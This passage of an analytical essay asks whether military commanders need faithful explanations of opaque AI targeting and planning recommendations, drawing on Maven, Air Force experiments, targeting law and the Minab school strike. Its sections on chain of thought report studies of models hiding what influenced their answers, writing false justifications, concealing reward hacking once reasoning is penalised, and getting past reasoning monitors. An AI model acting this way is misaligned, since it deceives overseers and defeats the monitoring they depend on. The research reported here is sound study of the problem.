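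Later versions are less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed for accurate targeting, but Probasco's hundredfold difference is in staff. The director of the US geospatial intelligence agency said the corps could "match and even exceed" the earlier performance, according to Breaking Defense. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development in the corps, gave a much smaller ratio for a different task. According to Hvylya's retelling of a report in *The Economist*, he said Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower.

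The baseline of 2,000 people is also uncertain. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes a targeting cell that worked with the other planners in its operations centre before any attack. If the 2,000 include much of that wider staff, many may also have had other duties, in which case the real saving is smaller than a factor of 100.

Even if the figure is accurate, Probasco attributes it mainly to reducing manual work, not to reasoning nobody can follow. Maven gives artillery staffs direct access to satellite data, marks objects for analysts to review and passes requests electronically between desks, much of which is otherwise done by hand. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, as the think tank CSIS reports in *What Is Maven Smart System,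 and What Does It Do?*. If software did all the gathering, the same analysts could do about 33 times as much analysis without reasoning any better.

In one test, AI alone identified objects less precisely than people did. O'Callaghan told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its precision was 44 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for people alone. When people used the AI to decide where to look, the figure exceeded 95 per cent. The AI was useful because it narrowed down the material and people could see whether it was right.

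### The Air Force's planning experiments

Better evidence comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools with military staff.

The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, was about choosing weapons for targets. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. By his figures, the wait for a set of plans was 120 times shorter with the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the software a 400-fold advantage by counting plans per second. Collins's *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH,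 spoke of recommendations coming 16 times as fast.

The software's plans were about as accurate as people's, according to the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley). One tool's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. As an example of the errors, the general told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that a plan might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor even though the weather was cloudy. Any officer who knows the weapon can understand why that is wrong, but has to notice it first. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need about five hours for a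 single problem.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, the best tool did beat people on quality. The tasks were wider and included protecting a drifting warship and investigating a strange radio signal. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports these results:

| | Time to produce plans | Plans considered viable and tactically valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
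| Best AI tool | Under 1 minute | 97% |

This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The Air Force has not published scores for the average tool or the best human team. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the software's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

Ohlund explained the result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems to solve in an hour under a lot of pressure. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered the details, but "The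 computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

This evidence suggests that the software's advantage is speed and memory. When it correctly matches a jammer to a radar because it has the whole table available, an officer can understand the match and could check it with the same table and a few hours. If plans arrive 18 minutes earlier, the commander can use some of that time to ask for explanations.

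Searching through many plans does create a milder problem. Ohlund notes that a bomber can approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance. An officer may see why the recommended route is good without being able to confirm that it is better than the 299 others. But to act on the recommendation, the commander only needs to know that it is better than what the staff would otherwise have done.

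*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund on early results from May 2026, which again showed faster decisions and the potential for many more viable options.

The way the Air Force scored the plans limits what we can conclude about premise 1. It counted a plan as a success if it was "considered viable and tactically valid". This suggests that evaluators could make sense of the plans, including those from the best tool. But they would probably have marked a military Move 37 as an error, just as Go masters did with the original at first. To detect such a plan, the Air Force would have to play out the plans its evaluators reject, at least in simulation, and see whether any of them win. Detecting one may become harder, because Ohlund says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the team is moving on to ambiguous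 problems with "no perfect answer", where even the evaluators may disagree about which plan was best.

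## Whether an explanation can be both true and understandable

Grandmasters and staff officers can follow many recommendations they would never have made, but an explanation they can follow may still be false, and false explanations are often easier to follow than true ones. If every explanation of an opaque model that people can follow is partly false, no commander can follow an entirely true one, and premise 2 holds however much time the commander has.

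### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin defends something close to this, though for a different purpose. Hill and Blair conclude that commanders should stop relying on explanations, while Rudin concludes that developers should stop relying on opaque models. Rudin's argument concerns post hoc explanations, which it treats as a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. It has five steps:

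1. An explanation that matched everything the opaque model computes would be the same model.
2. If people could follow it, the original would have been interpretable all along and would need no separate explanation.
3. An explanation that people can follow must therefore differ from a truly opaque model in some cases.
4. The user doesn't know which cases those are.
5. The user therefore can't trust the explanation, or the model it explains.

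Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation and the model give the same output. If *f* is the model and *g* the explanation,

fidelity = P(*g*(x) = *f*(x))

Rudin gives the example of an explanation with 90 per cent fidelity, which is wrong about the model in one case out of ten. The errors could matter more to a commander than that figure suggests, because an average doesn't show where they are. Suppose a planning system makes 90 routine recommendations and 10 surprising ones. An explanation that matches the system on 86 of the routine ones and 4 of the surprising ones has 90 per cent fidelity, but it is wrong about 6 of the 10 recommendations that most need explaining.

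### High fidelity with the wrong reason

An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still be false about how the model reached them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In all the datasets Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race. A second model could therefore imitate one of these models fairly well by using race. The explanation to a judge would then be that the original model predicts an arrest because the person is black, even though that model doesn't use race.

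Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the secret risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Even if COMPAS doesn't use race, it could still treat black defendants unfairly.

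A wrong explanation leads an officer to check the wrong thing. Suppose a network flags vehicles by engine heat, and nearly all the hot vehicles in its test data are on roads. The explanation "flagged because it is on a road" might match the network's decisions 95 times out of 100. An officer who believed it would check the vehicle's position and never ask whether the heat came from a burning wreck.

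An explanation can also be true but leave out too much. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look almost the same. An analyst who learns that the back of a truck influenced a network still doesn't know whether the network detected launch tubes or a tarpaulin. Researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. An army could also ask for the map for a wrong label.

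### One decision instead of the whole model

Rudin's argument is weak at its first step, which assumes that an explanation has to reproduce the whole model. A commander may need only the considerations that decided one case. Rudin accepts that even a large model made of logical rules can give a small explanation for each decision. In a decision tree with 10,000 leaves, for example, the fourteen or so questions that lead to an answer explain it completely and exactly.

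A neural network has no such short path, because every input passes through all its layers. Any readable account of its output has to leave something out, but an account can be incomplete without being false. An engineer who reports that a bridge collapsed because a flood washed away one pier has told the truth without listing the load on every bolt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the output, even if it doesn't describe every computation.

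Staff can partly test the explanation of a particular decision by removing an input and running the network again. Suppose the software explains that the network chose the railway yard because the brigade's bridging equipment is there. If the network still ranks the yard first without the equipment in the data, the explanation was probably false, however accurately the software explains other decisions. If the yard drops to fifth place, the equipment mattered. After this test, the user knows more than step 4 assumes.

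This test can't show that nothing else mattered, because thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways and the staff can try only a few. Deleting a fact may also create a situation unlike anything in the training data, such as an armoured brigade with no means of crossing water, and the network's output for that situation may mean very little.

Step 5 also draws its conclusion too quickly. An imperfect explanation is a reason to trust the explanation less, but the army can still measure the model's accuracy by testing it. Rudin's conclusion is strongest where nobody has tested the model on similar cases and the explanation is the only evidence that it works.

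Sometimes it is most useful to know what the model left out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to take that into account themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Similarly, a commander with a fresh report from a scout needs to know whether the network already used it. If it did, adjusting the recommendation would count the same information twice. A list of the network's inputs is enough to settle this, and it is both true and easy to understand.

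### How much of a model an explanation conveys

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much of an opaque model its explanations capture. They turned each explanation into a predictor and tested it on new cases.

Suppose an opaque model estimates the chance that a truck will break down, and the average is 20 per cent. According to the explanation, this truck's mileage adds 10 points, its age adds 5 and a recent repair subtracts 8. Adding these to the average gives 27 per cent. If the model's own estimate is 45 per cent, the explanation does not account for 18 points.

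They did this for four explanation methods, four types of opaque model and 13 real datasets. The scores below are for predicting the actual outcome. Each score is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Opaque models, average | 0.917 |
| Interpretable model that adds up one curve per input | 0.900 |
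| Predictor built from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear formula | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

SHAP divides credit for a model's output among its inputs, while LIME fits a simple formula around a single case. Selbæk and Hammer think the results tend to count against Rudin's position, because a user who adds SHAP to the opaque model keeps its higher accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

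That is true on average, but the SHAP predictor, like other models that add up separate effects, systematically misses inputs that matter only in combination. According to Selbæk and Hammer, such combinations also account for the opaque models' remaining lead. The explanation therefore leaves out what makes the opaque models better. When the researchers compared the SHAP predictor with the opaque models' outputs instead of the real outcomes, it accounted for only about 80 per cent of the variation.

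This supports premise 2 more than the table suggests. If a network beats the readable model because it uses a predictive combination of inputs, a list of each input's separate contribution won't show the combination.

Explanations can also look better than they are. The SHAP contributions for any one case add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and its average output, but made-up contributions could have the same total, so the sum doesn't show that the explanation is accurate. Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose and tested whether common quality measures detected the damage. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs rated the damaged version higher about two thirds of the time, because random noise tends to exaggerate a few inputs. An army that chose its explanation software for short, clear lists could end up with the less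 accurate product.

### What language models write about their reasoning

Language models seem able to give explanations that are both true and understandable, because they can write their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. This text, called chain of thought, can help produce the answer, so it isn't a post hoc explanation in the usual sense. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7 per cent of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on it as an account of how the model works.

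Relying on a model's explanation of its own answer is risky because the explanation can be clear but incomplete. Researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the process resembled looking up a rough answer in a table, for a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. The answer was right, but the explanation left out the rough lookup.

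To measure how common this is, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer. When the hint changes the model's choice, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports.

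*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 openly downloadable models, including a small version of Nvidia's Nemotron, one of the model families that Palantir has named as replacements for Claude. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Some of the variation comes from measurement, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

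Young found that when a hint appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the model did not mention it almost half the time. A brief could therefore recommend the bridge because the general is known to favour it, but give only reasons about tanks and rivers. In a keyword count, the hint also appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Commanders read the answer, usually after the staff have shortened it, so they may never see the more revealing reasoning text.

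Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse leaving something out with getting it wrong. A hint can change the written steps, and through them the answer, without the text naming it. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. When models had more room to reason, they also mentioned hints far more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings.

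The objection is a good argument against treating all written reasoning as fiction, but it helps the commander less. If the general's preference produced the recommendation, the commander needs to know that, whether the text is false or just incomplete.

Plausible reasoning can also mislead a checker. Exame describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the result. In other experiments, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

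### Training a model to give acceptable reasons

An army could respond by grading a model's reasoning during training and penalising whatever officers object to. A small experiment at Google on reward hacking shows how this can go wrong. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score through a shortcut, without doing the task properly. For example, a planning model might exploit a fault in a wargame instead of finding a good plan.

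Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

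This was a single small run, but it bears on the rule in premise 3. If developers train a system until officers accept its explanations, the explanations may become acceptable while the recommendations stay the same. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training on its monitors' verdicts about a model's reasoning.

Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as their basic training on text improves. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Models can't yet do without the text, though. thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon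 can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, but does worse on hard tasks when it does.

### What readable reasoning costs

Developers can also train models directly to produce readable reasoning, and some evidence from this approach supports the constraint argument. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check under time pressure. They then rewarded the model for correct solutions that a much weaker model could verify, while training it in another role to write wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept. People became better at judging its solutions, but its accuracy improved less than with rewards for correct answers alone.

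That is a real loss of accuracy, though the evidence comes from school mathematics and an older generation of models. Later work at OpenAI suggests that developers can sometimes avoid this loss by using more computing power. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that a fairly small model that uses the extra computing power to reason at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and that the smaller model is easier to check.

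Longer reasoning also takes longer to read. At 250 words a minute, an officer needs 40 minutes to read 10,000 words. A staff planning an operation over several days has time for that, and can divide the text among its members. For a decision due in twenty minutes, someone would have to summarise the reasoning, and the summary might leave out the same things that the answers in Young's tests left out.

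### People misreport their reasons too

Commanders already act on advice from people, whose brains they cannot inspect either. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a reserve US Army lawyer and adviser to the American Red Cross, argues that critics of military AI overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions.

One experiment Kovite describes is much like the hint tests. Students memorised pairs of words, and those who had seen "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely as the others to answer "Tide" when asked to name a laundry detergent. When asked why, nobody mentioned the words. They said that they liked the box or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right, because if the words doubled the rate, about half of the students who saw them and answered "Tide" would have done so anyway. But the other half gave reasons that left out the effect of the words on their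 answer.

In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs and explained their choice. Sometimes the researcher secretly switched the photographs before they explained. People noticed only a quarter of the switches. When they didn't notice, they readily explained why they preferred the woman they had rejected.

People were better at reporting what influenced them when the influence was easy to notice and seemed plausible to them. So an officer can probably report that a missing bridge changed the plan, but may not realise that last week's ambush also influenced it.

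Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Petrov gave several reasons: an attack with only five missiles made no sense, the warning system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. But he also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite thinks probably decided the matter. Nobody can check that now, but it would hardly have mattered to his superiors, because they could have examined the radar and counted the missiles themselves. Petrov's reasons were a good justification for his decision even if they didn't faithfully explain how he made it.

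Kovite hoped in 2019 that explainable AI would report its reasons more accurately than people do. The hint tests suggest that was optimistic for language models. But the comparison with people still weakens premise 3, because a rule requiring faithful explanations would also exclude much of the advice from human staff.

### What armies have for officers

A defender of the rule can answer that commanders trust officers because of safeguards that don't depend on officers describing their own minds accurately. Some of these safeguards may be missing for machines.

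A commander can question an officer, ask what would change the recommendation and notice hesitation, but this is far from foolproof. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing about 40 civilians. Before the strike, one of the crew asked whether they had the right target and whether the people outside might be civilians. The reply from the ground was that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. This was circular, because it assumed that the crew was looking at the right compound. A language model could easily produce the same reply, though Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to reason this way. But staff can change one fact, erase the model's memory of its first answer and ask again, which they can't do with a person.

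Shared training is harder to replace. A commander and a staff officer have studied the same doctrine and probably made the same beginner's mistakes. When the officer says a road is passable, the commander knows roughly what the officer checked and what a tired person might have missed. A network that recognises launchers by the test range in the background makes a mistake no officer would make, so experience with people doesn't prepare the commander to look for it.

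The commander may also have worked with the officer for years. A machine could in principle have a better record than any person, because an army can run it through thousands of test cases and count the errors. But that record no longer applies when a contractor replaces the model, whereas an officer's record still applies after a move to a new headquarters.

Finally, officers are accountable for their advice. They know beforehand that they can lose a command or face a court martial for inventing a reason for a strike. Nobody can punish a network in a way that would make it more careful. An army can hold responsible the people who built, tested and approved the network, but they are usually far from the decision and may never have seen the recommendation.

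## What law and military policy require a commander to understand

Officers are responsible for their advice, and commanders for acting on it. Under premise 3, commanders may act on a recommendation only when they have a faithful explanation that they can follow. Neither the law of armed conflict nor the main policies on military AI contain this rule. The policies require people to understand what a system can do, how its developers built it and where it fails. The law requires a commander to have good grounds for certain beliefs about the target, which is different from understanding the software.

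### The policy texts

Five texts come up most often in this debate:

| Text | Operative words | What people must understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Defense Department's AI ethical principles, 2020 (traceability) | "appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" | How developers built the system and how it works in general |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Enough to exercise that judgment |
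| NATO's AI strategy, 2021 (explainability and traceability) | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | The application, to an unstated degree |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" | What the system can and can't do |
| Red Cross position on autonomous weapons, 2021 | effects "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" | What the weapon will do once someone activates it |

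None of these texts mentions the reasons behind an individual recommendation. NATO's principle comes closest to premise 3 because it uses the word "explainability", but it covers AI applications as a whole and doesn't specify who has to understand them. Sullivan notes in his Lieber Institute article that NATO reaffirmed the principle when it revised its strategy in 2024 but set no goals for achieving it, and that the Political Declaration leaves out explainability. The declaration's signatories instead promise "transparent and auditable" data sources, design procedures and documentation, which a developer could provide even for a completely opaque network.

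The Red Cross wording is the strictest of the five, but it concerns a weapon's effects. An engineer may be able to predict and explain where a weapon will strike without being able to trace its calculations. For decision-support software, the Red Cross mainly asks that it assist, rather than replace, human judgment in decisions that endanger life.

Knowing a system's limits can be more useful to an officer than knowing how it works internally. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. An officer who knows this will distrust a detection made in fog, while an engineer who could trace every calculation but had never seen results from fog might trust it.

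None of the five is a law. The directive binds the Pentagon as internal policy, the Declaration is explicitly non-binding, and the Red Cross can only urge governments to adopt its position. The directive covers weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to an officer largely falls outside it.

The directive still seems to be in force. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) described it in September as a current requirement. The directive also told developers of AI-enabled weapons to follow the 2020 ethical principles, so those principles have some basis in a standing rule. It is hard to judge from outside how much weight the Pentagon now gives them.

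The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy changed the priorities around these texts. Oliverio reports that it calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows around what AI can currently do. It also requires officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that suppliers cannot impose tighter limits. That leaves the law of armed conflict as the main outside constraint on how a commander uses a purchased model.

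### What targeting law asks of a commander

Three principles govern attacks. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, summarises them as distinction, proportionality and precaution.

**Distinction** means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A road bridge is normally a civilian object, but it becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". This definition comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined, but according to Just Security, lawyers widely regard the definition as binding on all states through custom. The treaty also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object such as a school is not in military use.

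**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm the commander expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates.

**Precaution** requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm.

Courts apply these rules to what the commander knew or should have known at the time. The classic case is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this one because the danger had looked real to him. The Yugoslavia tribunal later judged proportionality by what a "reasonably well-informed person" would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available".

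This standard, usually called that of the reasonable commander, protects someone who had good grounds for a false belief, but not someone who could easily have found out the truth and didn't look. The grounds may come from any source. A commander may rely on a scout's report without knowing how the scout's eyes work, but may not have good grounds for relying on a scout known for false reports.

Many AI recommendations don't involve an attack. When a commander decides to withdraw, move reserves or march around an enemy, proportionality may never arise as a legal question. Only a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies. So the law requires least for the kind of brilliant manoeuvre that Hill and Blair fear commanders will reject.

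### Whether opacity undermines the commander's judgment

Sullivan argues in the Lieber Institute article that a commander who doesn't know what a system's output is based on cannot properly apply any of the three principles. His case is strongest on proportionality. An AI system may estimate civilian harm very accurately, but the value of destroying a target changes as the campaign changes. Germany has stated that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible, and Canada requires the commander to have an "honest and reasonable expectation" that the attack will contribute to success. If software has weighed harm against advantage in a way the commander doesn't know, the commander no longer controls the assessment.

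Suppose the network in the invented river example recommends striking the bridge and adds only that the strike is proportionate. A commander who approves the strike on this basis has not made a proportionality judgment, because the commander can't tell whether the network counted the ambulances that use the bridge. The network may also have failed to account for the early arrival of friendly reserves, which makes delaying the brigade worth very little.

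But suppose the software reports an expected delay of 21 hours, about four civilians on the bridge at any moment before the ten o'clock curfew, and almost none afterwards. The commander can weigh these figures and order the strike for eleven. To do so, the commander needs separate estimates of the delay and the number of civilians, with some idea of how reliable they are. An opaque model can supply this information, and nobody needs to know why the network ranked the bridge above the fuel depot.

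Salmanowitz makes a related point about autonomous weapons. Commanders already use systematic methods to estimate civilian harm, and operators could set a limit in advance on acceptable harm for each type of target, so a human would make the value judgment. But Sullivan's point about changing circumstances still applies, since a limit that made sense when it was set may be far too high a few days later.

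Sullivan's argument is harder to answer when the system's output is the only evidence. An officer can look at a bridge through a drone's camera, but usually can't see whether someone belongs to an armed group. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but, as Sullivan notes, international law has no agreed definition of direct participation. Under American naval guidance, combatants are to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. If a program scores a man as a probable fighter from his phone records and gives the officer only the number, the officer has no facts on which to base that determination.

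### Whether a good record is enough

Simpson takes the opposite view, that a good enough record can justify acting on unexplained advice. Among legal writings, the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) comes close to this view. In it, William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, presents ten questions without claiming to settle them. He suggests that trust comes in degrees, and that how much a system deserves depends on factors such as its proven performance and the consequences of failure. Decisions about nuclear weapons, he says, might require a trust level of ten out of ten.

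Boothby also divides the work between the state and the commander. Before issuing a weapon, a state reviews whether its forces can use it lawfully, and commanders are entitled to assume that the equipment they receive has passed this review. He thinks the same should hold for decision support systems, within the limits set by the state's instructions for use. On this view, commanders need to know those limits and stay within them, while testers and developers deal with how the system works internally.

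A test record can help the commander at the river. Suppose that in 200 night-time tests the software reported a bridge clear of civilians, and that 190 of those bridges were clear while the other ten had about 20 people on each. A bridge that the software reports clear would then have about one person on it on average (5 per cent of 20). The commander can weigh that risk against the 21-hour delay without knowing anything about the network.

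The commander still has to check, even with a 95 per cent success rate. If a drone could fly over the bridge before the strike, sending it is a feasible precaution, and the commander should take it. The success rate also doesn't show whether a day's delay is worth the risk to civilians.

Boothby also worries that a system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. For instance, if every empty bridge in the tests was dark, the network might report a crowded bridge as clear during a power cut. An explanation could expose this fault, but so could a test with crowds on unlit bridges, if testers thought to run one. Boothby therefore wants testers to have a complete list of what can make a system fail, including hacking, bias and deception by the AI itself, but nobody is likely to have such a list for a large neural network.

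He mentions two further problems. When several AI systems feed into one another, even a good explanation of each may not explain what they do together. And when a person makes a mistake, others can usually find out what went wrong and learn from it, which may be impossible with an opaque system.

The railway yard is the hardest test for both arguments. A photograph of the bridging equipment there would give the commander grounds to treat the yard as a military objective. Without such evidence, the commander has only the network's record to rely on. It is unsettled whether a record alone can make a belief about a particular target reasonable, and Boothby leaves the question open. With civilians at risk, a cautious legal adviser would probably advise against the strike.

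Premise 3 is therefore false as a description of current rules, but part of it holds for attacks, where commanders need evidence about the target that they can assess for themselves. When an opaque system's output is the only evidence, this requirement may block the same recommendations that premise 3 would. An army can often meet this requirement by gathering more evidence, without replacing or explaining the model.

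### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. If a model whose reasoning nobody could follow caused the strike, that would be a strong argument for adopting the rule in premise 3, which no text now contains.

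The public evidence is incomplete. American officials have told journalists what the Pentagon's investigation found, but the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, and there is no public sign that it has been released since. A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September, but the United States had not responded to its requests for information.

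The reported findings suggest that the strike relied on old intelligence. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017. Satellite images from the following year showed bright paint and a football field. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note went into a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. The school therefore ended up on lists of "verified targets", the term used in the July 2026 *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* from the Office of Senator Kaine.

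According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. Common Dreams, which also covers the CNN report, says three sources described such warnings to senior officials.

News reports link AI to the strike in two ways. First, Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess danger to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site. Second, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.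 Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the attack. It has since added a tool to Maven that looks for such faults.

Earlier, in March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* put less weight on AI and attributed the error to people. The two accounts are compatible, since relying on software for a check it wasn't designed to do is also a human error.

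It remains unknown whether an AI model selected or ranked the school, or whether Maven only displayed an entry that people had put in a database years before. It is also not public whether a language model handled the target, or what the officers who approved the strike saw on their screens. The intelligence is in dispute too. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission reported that the United States had acted on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That is hard to reconcile with a simple failure to update a database, though both could have played a part.

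According to the account officials gave Bloomberg, the knowledge missing at Minab was how old the intelligence was and that Maven wasn't checking it. A faithful explanation of a recommendation to strike the school might have been that the database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. That explanation would have been true and easy to follow, and it would have satisfied the rule in premise 3, but the missiles would still have hit the school.

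The date of the satellite image and a plain statement of what Maven does not check would have been much more useful. The Political Declaration and the Pentagon's principles already cover this kind of knowledge about data and limitations. But the warnings CNN described contained very similar information, and commanders reportedly went ahead anyway, and no rule about what commanders must understand helps if they disregard what they have been told.

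The legal argument also depends on verification. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, and had therefore committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The US government rejects the findings, and some lawyers who criticize the attack doubt the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the war-crimes analysis, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case.

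The reasonable commander standard may produce different results for different people. Semafor points out that a reviewer who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A senior officer who had been warned that the information was old has a much weaker defense. Much then depends on whether a check was feasible. If comparing a site with a recent image took ten minutes, which is only a guess, twenty analysts could have checked the first day's roughly 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours.

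### Approval without time to check

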